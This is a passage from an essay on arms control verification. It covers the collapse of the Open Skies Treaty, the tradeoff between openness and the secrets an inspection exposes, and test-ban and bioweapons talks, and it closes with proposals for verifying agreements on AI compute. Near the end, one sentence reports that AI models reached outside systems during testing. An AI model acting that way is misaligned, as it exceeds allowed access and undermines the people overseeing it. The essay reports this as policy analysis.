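Russia seems to have had some choice about imposing the restriction, though Sokov thinks it was bound to do so once it had recognized the two regions. It recognized them in August 2008 but did not close the strip for nearly two years. During that time Georgia and Russia, which had just fought a war, flew over each other's territory with Britain as a partner. Russia also reopened the strip for a time in 2018 without changing its view of the regions' status.

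Georgia responded in April 2012 by refusing all Russian flights. This was the larger restriction by area because it closed a whole country, and the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that Washington never seemed to mind. Georgia saw this as a matter of sovereignty, according to Davis's SIPRI yearbook chapter, *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

The dispute then spread to the other members. At the quota talks in October 2017, Russia asked for a flight over Georgia, and Georgia withheld its consent to the full set of quotas for 2018. The treaty carries over each state's quotas from the previous year when talks deadlock, but no member made a regular quota flight in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020) gives another reason for the delays, that the United States was blocking approval of new Russian cameras until late 2018.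 Both disputes may have held up American and Russian missions, but the one over cameras would not explain why flights stopped among all 34 members.

Flights resumed in 2019, after Russia left Georgia out of its requests. In April 2018 Russia had reopened the strip on condition that Georgia accept Russian missions again. Georgia did not, and in April 2019 Russia refused to let a Swedish, German and American mission enter the strip.

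### The refused flight over Tsentr-2019

In September 2019 Russia approved the plan for a two-segment American and Canadian mission. The second segment would cross the area of Tsentr, a large exercise Russia holds every four years. On 20 September air traffic controllers refused that segment. The Russian Foreign Ministry says that so many aircraft and air defense units were active that the controllers could not keep the flight safe. It also says the observers declined Russia's offer of new dates and extra time.

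Russia has a partial defense under the treaty, which lets a host offer another time when a route crosses dangerous airspace. But that rule applies at the planning stage, when the host has four hours to object, and Russia already knew about the exercise when it approved the route. A later flight would also have been much less useful to the observers, who wanted to see the exercise.

This refusal affected one segment of one mission, but it probably hid more than the other two restrictions. Russia had spent a decade arranging its large exercises so that foreign officers had no right to watch them, and an Open Skies flight was one of the few remaining ways to observe them without an invitation. According to Sokov, the United States had been complaining since 2013 about refusals during large exercises.

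### American restrictions

The United States responded to the Kaliningrad limit in 2017, though Reif and Bugos date part of the response to 2016. It limited Russian flights over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet has its headquarters, to 900 kilometers, kept Russian aircraft within 24 nautical miles of the coast around Alaska's Aleutian Islands, and ended overnight stops for Russian crews at several airfields. Reif and Bugos also report a restriction near the missile defense base at Fort Greely in Alaska.

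The United States had a stronger legal case on Hawaii than Russia had on Kaliningrad, because Hawaii is thousands of kilometers from the mainland and so qualifies for a separate limit. Russia replied that Washington had measured from the wrong kind of airfield, and that a correct calculation gave at least 1,160 kilometers. Graef describes the overnight stops as a courtesy, but the Russian Foreign Ministry called their loss a violation and said it left crews working shifts of up to 16 hours. Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American missions.

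The retaliatory American limits did not work. Russia kept its Kaliningrad limit for years afterwards and could now point to the American limits when anyone complained. The State Department continued to report that the United States was complying with the treaty.

From 2005 to 2017, the public versions of the State Department's yearly compliance reports expressed serious concerns about Russia's conduct under Open Skies but did not formally find it "in violation". The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration prepared by itself, made that finding. By then the Kaliningrad limit was nearly four years old and the closed strip nearly eight, so the change had more to do with the new administration than with anything Russia had recently done. Sokov adds that the Obama administration had reportedly come close to the same finding in 2016.

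### Were the flights helping Russia choose targets?

The most alarming American charge concerned Russia's use of Open Skies images rather than a restriction. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said in May 2020 that Russia "appears" to use the images to help it target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision weapons. American officers had made similar claims since 2016, when the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, told Congress that Russia was getting "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports.

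The worry arose while Russia was moving from film to digital cameras. Digital images are easier to process, but the 30-centimeter resolution limit applied to them too. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group, notes that anyone can buy satellite images with a finer resolution of 25 centimeters. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the US Navy's missile submarine program, told Congress in 2016 that the flights added "only incremental value" to Russia's other sources. Graef considers the targeting charge far-fetched.

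The administration's arguments were also hard to reconcile. Marshall Billingslea, its arms control envoy, said commercial images available "in a matter of seconds" now served the treaty's purpose. Critics quoted by Reif and Bugos asked how the flights could be obsolete and still give Russia something it could not get elsewhere.

A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the United States and its allies used the flights to photograph infrastructure that a satellite has trouble capturing in one pass, including Russian railways that might carry nuclear warheads. If so, the flights presumably also helped Russia map American railways, especially as its fleet of reconnaissance satellites had been shrinking. Russia probably did learn useful things, but commercial images are good enough to locate ports and power stations, which don't move.

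Russia replied that Washington itself had insisted on opening every part of each country, and that American crews over Russia filmed "not only parks and beaches". Under the treaty, members may use the images only for its purposes, so picking targets with them would arguably be a breach, but no member can check what another does with a photograph. Ford called the practice "not a violation per se" and would not describe the evidence. Sokov points out that Moscow had raised the same objection when it turned down Eisenhower's proposal as a license to spy.

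### Who needed the flights

The United States could give up Open Skies more easily than its allies. When it signed the treaty, most analysts expected the flights to add little to what American satellites already showed. Most other members have no reconnaissance satellites, so the flights let them check on Russia without relying on Washington. Members without suitable aircraft could join another country's mission or order its pictures. Planes can also fly under cloud, and governments can show the pictures to other diplomats more freely than secret satellite images.

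Washington offered to give its allies more satellite images to fill the gap. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that it takes time to clear such images for release, and that an accused government can dismiss commercial ones as doctored. Open Skies pictures are harder to dismiss because the accused government's own officers were on the plane.

Treaty members could agree on the pictures and still disagree about what they showed. In the summer of 2014, when Western governments were warning of a Russian build-up near Ukraine, members flew 19 missions over the area. The Russian Foreign Ministry says these flights proved there was no build-up. Kertysova (2021), in *Closing the Open Skies*, credits flights over the conflict with helping to debunk disinformation.

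The treaty also had defenders inside the Trump administration. James Mattis, the defense secretary, wrote to a senator in May 2018 that membership was in the United States' best interests despite Russia's record. He also complained about the two American observation planes, which were so old that the United States completed only 64% of its scheduled flights over Russia in 2017. Breakdowns and maintenance therefore probably reduced American observation more that year than all the Russian restrictions did.

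### The American exit

Press reports in October 2019 said that President Trump intended to leave the treaty, and the United States gave formal notice on 22 May 2020. Pompeo said Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. A December 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice, but it did not do so. Trump had said when signing the law that the requirement raised constitutional concerns.

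Tim Morrison, a former Trump official, made the case for leaving the treaty in *Russia Flouts Another Treaty. So We're Leaving It*. He argued that arms control is a means to security and that a president should weigh what each side gets from an agreement. By that measure the American case had some force, since the United States had better satellites and would have had to pay for new aircraft, while Russia bent the rules.

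The Arms Control Association's *Potential U.S. Open Skies Withdrawal Announcement Coming Soon* describes a letter in which former secretaries George Shultz and William Perry and former senator Sam Nunn urged Trump to solve the compliance problems through "professional, pragmatic diplomacy". A group of retired European commanders and defense ministers pointed out that after a US withdrawal, Russia could still observe American forces in Europe, while the United States could no longer fly over Russia. Twelve European governments said they shared the concerns about Russia but would stay in the treaty.

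Neither negotiation nor the threat to withdraw had resolved the Kaliningrad dispute. Six years of talks had not changed Russia's limit on flights there. The 505-kilometer flight came four months after reports that Trump would leave the treaty, which suggests that the threat had some effect. Sokov thinks Russia's concession came too late, because the administration had already decided to leave. After the notice of withdrawal, Moscow had little reason to offer more.

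Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator, suggested that the other members pause the treaty one minute before the American withdrawal took effect, so that a new president could cancel the withdrawal. Diplomats reportedly discussed this in Vienna, but nothing came of it, and the United States left on 22 November 2020. Reif and Bugos (2020) report in *U.S. Completes Open Skies Treaty Withdrawal* that an official told the Wall Street Journal that the government had "started liquidating the equipment". Joe Biden had condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration told Russia that it would not rejoin. The Air Force sent both Open Skies planes to an aircraft graveyard in Arizona that May and June.

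### Russia follows

At first Russia seemed likely to stay. Only 14% of its flights had gone over the United States, and in October 2020 the members agreed on quotas for 2021 that moved those flights to Europe. Moscow mainly feared that NATO members would keep passing their pictures of Russia to Washington, which would then benefit from the treaty without opening its own territory.

In November Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov demanded written guarantees that the other members would neither give the United States data from flights over Russia nor close any area because it contained American bases. On 22 December Russia gave them until 1 January to accept a binding rule on data, although the commission was not due to meet until 25 January. Sixteen European states refused on 30 December but offered to keep talking.

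The treaty already limited the images to members. Sokov notes that a new promise not to share them would have changed little, since NATO governments could still have passed on what they learned through ordinary intelligence exchanges. He reads the demand as a political one, meant to get the Europeans to show that they would make some effort to keep the treaty alive, and he thinks the sudden deadline ended whatever chance there was of that. The Europeans would have lost little by repeating in writing a rule that already bound them, though Moscow might then have pressed harder on the bases.

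Russia announced on 15 January 2021 that it was starting to withdraw, but took months to complete the formalities and said it would stay if the United States returned. Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, eleven days after the United States refused to rejoin. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) reports that deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the chapter was "closed forever". Russia's membership ended on 18 December 2021.

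### What remains

The treaty is still in force in late 2026. The OSCE lists Belarus among the 32 remaining members, although the Russian Foreign Ministry said in 2021 that Belarus would leave with Russia.

Twenty-eight of the 32 remaining parties now belong to NATO, whose members do not observe one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Kertysova argued in 2021 that the treaty was still worth keeping because Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia had received more than 40% of the quota flights by European members and Canada. She also suggested using the aircraft for disaster relief and environmental monitoring. In June 2021 Graef suggested that the treaty's survival depended largely on Ukraine, which received many flights and had its own observation plane. Eight months later Russia invaded, and the war has made unarmed observation flights over Ukraine impractical.

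## Why some measures could be checked and others could not

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors search its territory for signs of secret nuclear tests. But in December 1959 it signed the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers from the main member states enter any station on the continent at any time. Soviet officials evidently accepted inspectors in Antarctica because they had far fewer secrets there than at home.

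Comparing failed measures with ones that held, ideally between the same governments in the same years, helps explain the failures. Agreements that worked also had loose wording, suspicious partners and quarrels over access, so studying only the failures would not show what made the difference.

### Enough openness, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think governments are unwilling to allow unlimited inspections because they worry about what else the inspectors would learn. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also find out where its defenses are weak, and the inspector's government could use this in a war. This would help explain why rivals spend enormous sums on arms when they could negotiate much the same outcome and keep the money. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but that doesn't explain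 why governments don't remove the fear by letting the other side look wherever it likes.

A deal therefore needs enough openness that a cheater would expect to get caught, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage worth exploiting. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the rivals keep arming although both would prefer a deal.

In their mathematical model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. They could add inspections until any cheating showed up at once, and a state that cheated would then do no better than one that armed openly without a deal.

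Invented numbers can illustrate how the two tests interact. Suppose a state gains 4 if it cheats undetected and loses 6 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, cheating brings 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p, on average, which is a loss only when p exceeds 0.4. Suppose also that the deal is worth 2 to the state, and that inspections good enough to reach 0.4 expose secrets worth 1.6. The state still comes out ahead, and the deal holds. But if the forbidden and permitted work are in the same building, inspectors have to see more to be equally sure, the secrets exposed are worth 3.2, and the state refuses.

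Weaker inspections would not make the deal work for the shared building. If the cost of inspections rises in proportion to the chance of detection, the state can accept a chance of at most 0.25, and cheating would still bring in 1.5 on average. Satellites might make the deal work. If they alone gave the other side a 0.2 chance of catching a cheat, inspectors would need to supply only the remaining 0.2, at a cost of 1.6. In Coe and Vaynman's own, subtler model, the danger is that the inspecting side will break the deal to exploit what it has learned.

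### What the negotiators worried about

Coe and Vaynman searched the records of the superpower talks for signs that officials thought in these terms, and found them almost from the start. In a 1951 estimate, CIA analysts warned that thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but increase the "risk of sensitive disclosures by the US". They also compared what each side would learn. They expected the Soviets to learn a lot about atomic research, and the Americans to learn more about general conditions because Soviet society was so closed.

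Washington also worried about inspections, although in public it usually asked for them and Moscow refused. Coe and Vaynman report that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviets to say no. In 1984 the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies all opposed a Pentagon plan to offer unimpeded access to every military or government-owned site under a future chemical weapons treaty.

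The INF Treaty is their best case, because the two sides first failed and then succeeded in limiting the same missiles. In the 1980 to 1983 talks, the United States called for inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials became less keen as they thought about Soviet inspectors in their own plants. Some called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would have opened even a breakfast cereal factory to inspection. The CIA wanted to drop on-site inspection altogether.

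The final treaty gave each side continuous monitoring at only one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant was hard to monitor because it made both the banned SS-20 and the legal SS-25, which had the same first stage. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister, so monitors could tell the missiles apart without learning much else about the legal one. Even so, the Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were several centimeters larger than agreed.

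Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about the danger. Mikhail Gorbachev's circle came to think the generals were mostly hiding waste and disorder. Shevardnadze later wrote that the resistance was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

The argument also explains why a government with no banned weapons to hide might refuse inspectors. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. High-level American officials mistook the obstruction for a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

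### Weapons that resemble ordinary goods

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies are hardest to inspect without exposing other secrets. It classifies 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions are hard to tell apart. If the technology is widely used, they are more likely to see something valuable that is unrelated to the inspection.

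| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970, the earliest satellites | Inspections are risky but less necessary: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Inspections are necessary but tolerable: nuclear material, chemical weapons | "Dead zone": biotechnology since 1953, space systems since 1970, drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles |

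A uranium enrichment plant can supply a power station or a bomb program, so satellites can't show what it is for. But nuclear work is usually kept separate from other activities, so an inspector who measures uranium learns little about a country's tanks. Many countries have therefore accepted international inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, for which the Americans wanted inspections. In 1972, as part of SALT I, they froze the number of launchers without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which could count silos though not the missiles inside. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space launch sites by 1962. They argue that the difficulty then was that the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch facilities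 as the military. By 1971 the missiles were in silos, the space rockets had grown larger, and analysts could easily tell the two apart.

Both changes probably helped. The shrinking of the American lead probably did too, since the 1964 freeze would have locked in a lead that the Soviets had largely closed by 1972. Two cases are too few to show which of the three changes mattered most.

Talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle among the banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections close enough to settle such disputes would expose too much. Bad relations can't be the whole explanation, because the last round failed while the two governments were concluding the INF Treaty and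 making progress on START. Besides the difficulty of inspection, another possible explanation is Reagan's plan for missile defenses in space, since an administration that wanted weapons in orbit had less reason to limit them.

The classification has a weakness in the cases that matter most to this history. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as having a narrow military role and widespread civilian counterparts, yet they put chemicals among the manageable technologies and biotechnology in the dead zone. Scale may explain the difference. An army needs tons of nerve gas, and the ingredients can be traced through factories and shipping records, whereas a germ program can start from a vial and grow what it needs.

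### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the superpowers were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and their positions on the number of inspections differed by four a year. Seismographs could pick up many underground explosions from far away but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to some of the sites where the cause was unclear.

The United States had earlier asked for 12 to 20 inspection visits a year. By December 1962 it was asking for 8 to 10, according to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Kennedy hoped that Nikita Khrushchev would respond by raising the Soviet figure of two or three, but Khrushchev believed that he was already accepting an American offer. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* traces the confusion to two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, from which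 the Soviets apparently gathered that Washington would settle for two to four.

In April 1963 the United States and Britain lowered their demand to seven inspections a year. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that month, describes a further offer, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or a little more than four a year. On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three a year. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without inspectors, but not underground. This outcome fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well.

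It doesn't explain why Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, drawing on a history of the test-ban debates by the arms control scholar Nancy Gallagher. On this view, scientists can establish what their instruments will miss, but politicians decide whether verification is "adequate" despite the remaining risk. For example, a country could muffle a test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that the Soviets could do this, while supporters stressed how hard it was to dig such a cavity in secret.

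Three inspections a year might have been plenty for someone who worried about a whole series of secret tests, but far too few for someone who worried about a single one. In 1965 American officials estimated that a good seismic network would leave about nine events above a certain size unidentified in an average year. By a rough calculation, if one of the nine was a secret test and inspectors visited three at random, they would reach it a third of the time. With seven visits they would reach it more than three-quarters of the time. But if the cheat needed three tests that year to learn anything useful, three visits would find at least one of them about 76% of the time.

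The clearest evidence for Gallagher's view comes from the same year. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), in a once-secret history of its work under President Lyndon Johnson, reports finding that three inspections could now detect as much as seven could have in 1963. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought Washington should announce that it needed less than before. The Joint Chiefs thought a few inspections would make little difference, because small tests would be "undetected and unknown" and nobody would know where to send the inspectors. Better detection had closed the gap of 1963, but the two sides still did not agree. By then Moscow was offering no inspections, though the Americans had set the minimum of seven.

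Ifft (2014), a negotiator for decades, draws a similar distinction in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* between monitoring, which gathers information, and verification, which is the judgment political leaders make about that information. Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, goes further and criticizes treating arms control as a mainly technical way to stabilize deterrence.

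### The protocol of 2001

In *Arms Control and Verification*, Chayes (2021) links the deadlock over seven inspections to the failure of talks on verifying chemical and biological bans. If Moscow would not admit a few inspectors to look for craters and radioactive traces, it would not let them into laboratories. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention did not begin negotiating a protocol to add inspectors until January 1995.

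By the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their biological defense programs, their highest-containment laboratories, their vaccine plants and some other sites that worked with dangerous germs or had large fermenters. A new international organization would have sent staff to declared sites chosen at random. These visits would have been short and announced in advance, and the host would have largely controlled what the visitors saw. The organization could also have asked a member to clarify a doubtful declaration. If one member accused another of running a weapons site, investigators could have gone there only after a majority of the organization's executive council voted for it.

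On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the conference that the United States could not support the draft and that changes to the text would not fix it. Several other governments had complaints, but only the United States rejected the whole approach. It objected that the protocol would not catch cheats, would put defense and business secrets at risk, and would weaken controls on exports of dangerous materials. That December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

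The drug industry had lobbied against routine visits for years, partly because of Pfizer's dispute over Russian visitors in 1994. It reasonably feared theft, because a company may spend years breeding the microbe that makes its product, and a visitor who took a few living cells could grow more. American companies were more willing to accept investigations of specific suspicions, which most of them never expected to face.

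The biodefense objection came from inside the government. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by Coe and Vaynman, conclude that Washington gave up the chance to inspect Russian laboratories "primarily to protect its own biodefense program". The secret research that the New York Times revealed weeks after Mahley's speech included a small germ factory in the Nevada desert. The Pentagon had built it from equipment that anyone could buy, to find out whether a hostile state or a terrorist group could do the same unnoticed. The United States considered this legal defensive work, but a foreign inspector might not have agreed.

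Supporters and critics also disagreed about whether the protocol would have caught anyone. Critics said that a cheating state would work at an undeclared site or clean its fermenters before the visitors arrived. Supporters answered that they had never promised proof, but that the protocol would have forced a cheating state to lie in more detail, keep its lies consistent through repeated visits, and risk being noticed.

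The visits to Soviet and Russian institutes partly support each side, since Western experts with a defector's help found suspicious equipment but no decisive proof. The protocol would probably have hindered a program as large as Biopreparat, but it would have had little chance of detecting a few people working in a rented building.

Members might also never have used the biological draft's right to investigate a suspect site. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a rule more favorable to the accuser, under which a challenge inspection demanded by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. According to a review by NDU Press (2018), no member had ever requested one.

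### Three measures that held

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other, pointing guns at each other and occasionally colliding. In May 1967 an American destroyer scraped against Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required captains to stay clear of the other navy's formations, stop simulating attacks on its ships and use agreed signals. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints, mostly in private.

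The agreement did not limit weapons or open bases. When a captain broke the rules, the crew of the other ship saw it and often took photographs, so violations were almost certain to be detected and checking revealed almost no secrets. American navy officials reported that dangerous encounters became much rarer. The two navies kept using the agreement after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, when most other Soviet-American contacts were strained.

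The Incidents at Sea Agreement did little about submerged submarines, which are hard to observe and whose crews depend on staying hidden. Easy detection also could not stop deliberate acts, as in February 1988, when two Soviet ships bumped American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed the Americans' right to be there. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments should regulate behavior where they can't verify what a state possesses, but they acknowledge that a response can then come only after the damage.

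The Stockholm inspections required real openness. In August 1987 four American officers inspected an exercise near Minsk, the first such inspection on Soviet territory. They reported that their hosts had cooperated and that the exercise matched what Moscow had announced. That autumn Soviet officers inspected an exercise in Turkey. Inspectors looked at troops and tanks in open country, where they could confirm the size of an exercise without entering a factory or a laboratory.

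The Soviet military had nevertheless opposed inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". Oleg Grinevsky, who led the Soviet team in Stockholm, answered that the Soviet Union would learn useful things about American forces in return. The politicians overruled Akhromeyev and sent him to the talks to help conclude the deal.

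START, signed in 1991, dealt with something far more sensitive, the number of warheads on a long-range missile. The treaty counted each type of missile as carrying an agreed number. Inspectors could pick a missile at a base, and the host's crew uncovered its front end enough for them to check that it held no more warheads than that. The crew could drape covers over the warheads, so inspectors could count them but see little of their design. Each side also counted the other's silos by satellite and could check what it found against data the other had supplied.

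In its compliance reports, the United States complained that some Russian covers were so bulky that inspectors could not be sure of the warhead count. But it concluded at the end of the treaty that Russia had kept to the main limits, and the two sides carried out more than a thousand inspections before START expired in 2009. A few extra warheads might have escaped notice, but a breach large enough to change the balance would have involved many missiles at many bases. *Getting Out of the Starting Block*, published in *Scientific American* during the negotiations, had proposed this standard, defining effective verification as deterring "militarily significant" violations rather than catching every violation.

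Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, argues that START's successor had far weaker verification. Whether that mattered depends on how much verification is enough.

### Did relations between the governments decide everything?

A simpler explanation is that agreements work when rivals are getting along and fail when they are not. Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator, writes that Cold War arms control followed the ups and downs of relations between the superpowers. The two sides negotiated SALT I during the Vietnam War, but he does not count it as an exception because the Nixon administration deliberately kept the war from spoiling détente.

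The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, cites the strategist Colin Gray and doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they need for their political goals. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more moderately that two sides must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

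Politics clearly mattered a great deal. Moscow went from refusing inspectors in 1983 to admitting them in 1986, though tanks had become no easier to count. But good relations were not enough to solve the verification problem for anti-satellite weapons in the late 1980s, or for germ weapons in the 1990s, when Russia and the West were on better terms than at any time before or since. The Incidents at Sea agreement, meanwhile, survived the worst years of US-Soviet relations in the 1980s. An article in War on the Rocks reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of cases, that arms control is possible in both tense and calmer periods.

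The two explanations are harder to separate than either camp admits, because the risk of openness depends partly on what leaders believe. Coe and Vaynman count the Soviet change of mind on inspections as evidence for their theory, since Soviet leaders came to see the risk as mild. But Gorbachev's politics were a large part of the reason they did. If the theory defines the risk as whatever leaders decide it is, it can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Its predictions are firmer when the risk depends on something an outsider can check, such as whether banned and legal missiles leave the same factory. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. According to the New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible.

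The missiles and inspection procedures under New START were the same in 2023 as they had been before the pandemic. But when Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty that February, he complained that Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help and that the Americans now wanted to inspect such bases. The complaint was self-serving, since Russia had started the war, but a visit to a bomber base does pose a greater security risk when the visitors' government is arming a country that is attacking that base.

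Political relations also determine what happens to a state caught cheating, which neither satellites nor inspectors can settle. If the technology in the illustration stays the same but the penalty for getting caught falls from 6 to 1, cheating brings 4 − 5p on average, so honesty is the better choice only when the chance of detection exceeds 0.8. Even in the building with no other secrets, inspections that good would cost 3.2, and the deal that used to hold is no longer worth accepting. Gorbachev faced a high penalty over the Krasnoyarsk radar, while Putin faced a low one over the 9M729.

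## Which of these failures threaten agreements on AI

No treaty gives one government the right to check what another country's AI developers are doing. By December 2026 six American companies had made voluntary promises about safety, the British government had proposed principles for other governments to adopt, and researchers had worked out in some detail how rivals could verify a binding agreement. The researchers' proposals borrow heavily from Cold War arms control and share some of its weaknesses.

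### Promises, principles and plans

Most of the detailed proposals concern compute, the computation used to train or run an AI model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Developers train their most capable models on thousands of specialized chips over several months. Governments could agree that anyone planning a training run above some number of operations must declare it in advance, and then find ways to check the declarations.

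*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared computing happened as described and looking for large stocks of undeclared chips. Evidence could come from six largely independent "layers". Security features built into chips could attest to what the chips ran, devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic for confidential analysis, and sensors could track how much power the chips draw. The other three layers, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence, depend on people.

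*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also describes a simpler method, in which inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. Governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. Most of the technical methods need years of development, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the on-chip and off-chip devices until that work is done.

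Governments and companies have adopted much less.

| Arrangement | Who has agreed | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Developers that choose to take part | The US government vets advanced models for up to a month before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | An auditor that each company hires |
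| Manchester Compact, which Britain proposed in November 2026 | Nobody yet | "Independent experts", with no procedure yet |
| Declared training runs with inspections | Nobody | Chip counts, monitoring devices and site visits |

The executive order concerns national security risks, and Newsday reported that participation is voluntary. The companies promised more under the Accord. They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they stay within bounds, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing. The Accord creates no legal duties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*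 (Basu, 2026), President Donald Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also promised minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their commitment to board reviews is weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" hold one by the same date.

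Britain wants the G20 countries to agree on the Manchester Compact during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four principles: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

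### A legal business as cover

Biopreparat stayed hidden for so long partly because the Soviet Union had ordinary reasons to own fermenters, just as the United States and China have ordinary reasons to own data centers. Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programs, and a satellite photograph of the building can't distinguish these uses.

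A data center that can train a leading model is much easier to find than a germ laboratory, because it holds thousands of chips, draws a great deal of power and needs cooling to match. Scher and Thiergart think secret data centers may still be hard to detect, so they would track chips from the factory onward, since few companies can make the most advanced ones. The ABM Treaty's negotiators used similar logic when they restricted large radars, which took years to build.

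The weak point of chip tracking is that many chips left the factory long ago, so an inventory would begin with an error of unknown size. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that Singapore prosecutors charged three men in 2025 with misrepresenting the destination of servers that contained restricted American chips. Western control of the key supplies may also be temporary. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that it has a half-life of five to ten years.

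Even an accurate inventory of chips doesn't show what they are being used for. The Soviet Union kept factories idle so that it could start making germ weapons quickly, and a data center that answers customers' questions might similarly switch to training a new model. Scher and Thiergart suggest making the switch physically difficult. Engineers would connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to customers but not the far larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code. The INF Treaty had no rule like this, so Russia could argue about whether American launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

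Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that harmful AI models are harder to identify than prohibited missiles. INF inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25 by measuring neutrons. No instrument can do the same for a harmful AI model, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to settle disagreements between experts. A rule on compute avoids this problem by measuring how much arithmetic went into a model, but this does not show whether the model is dangerous.

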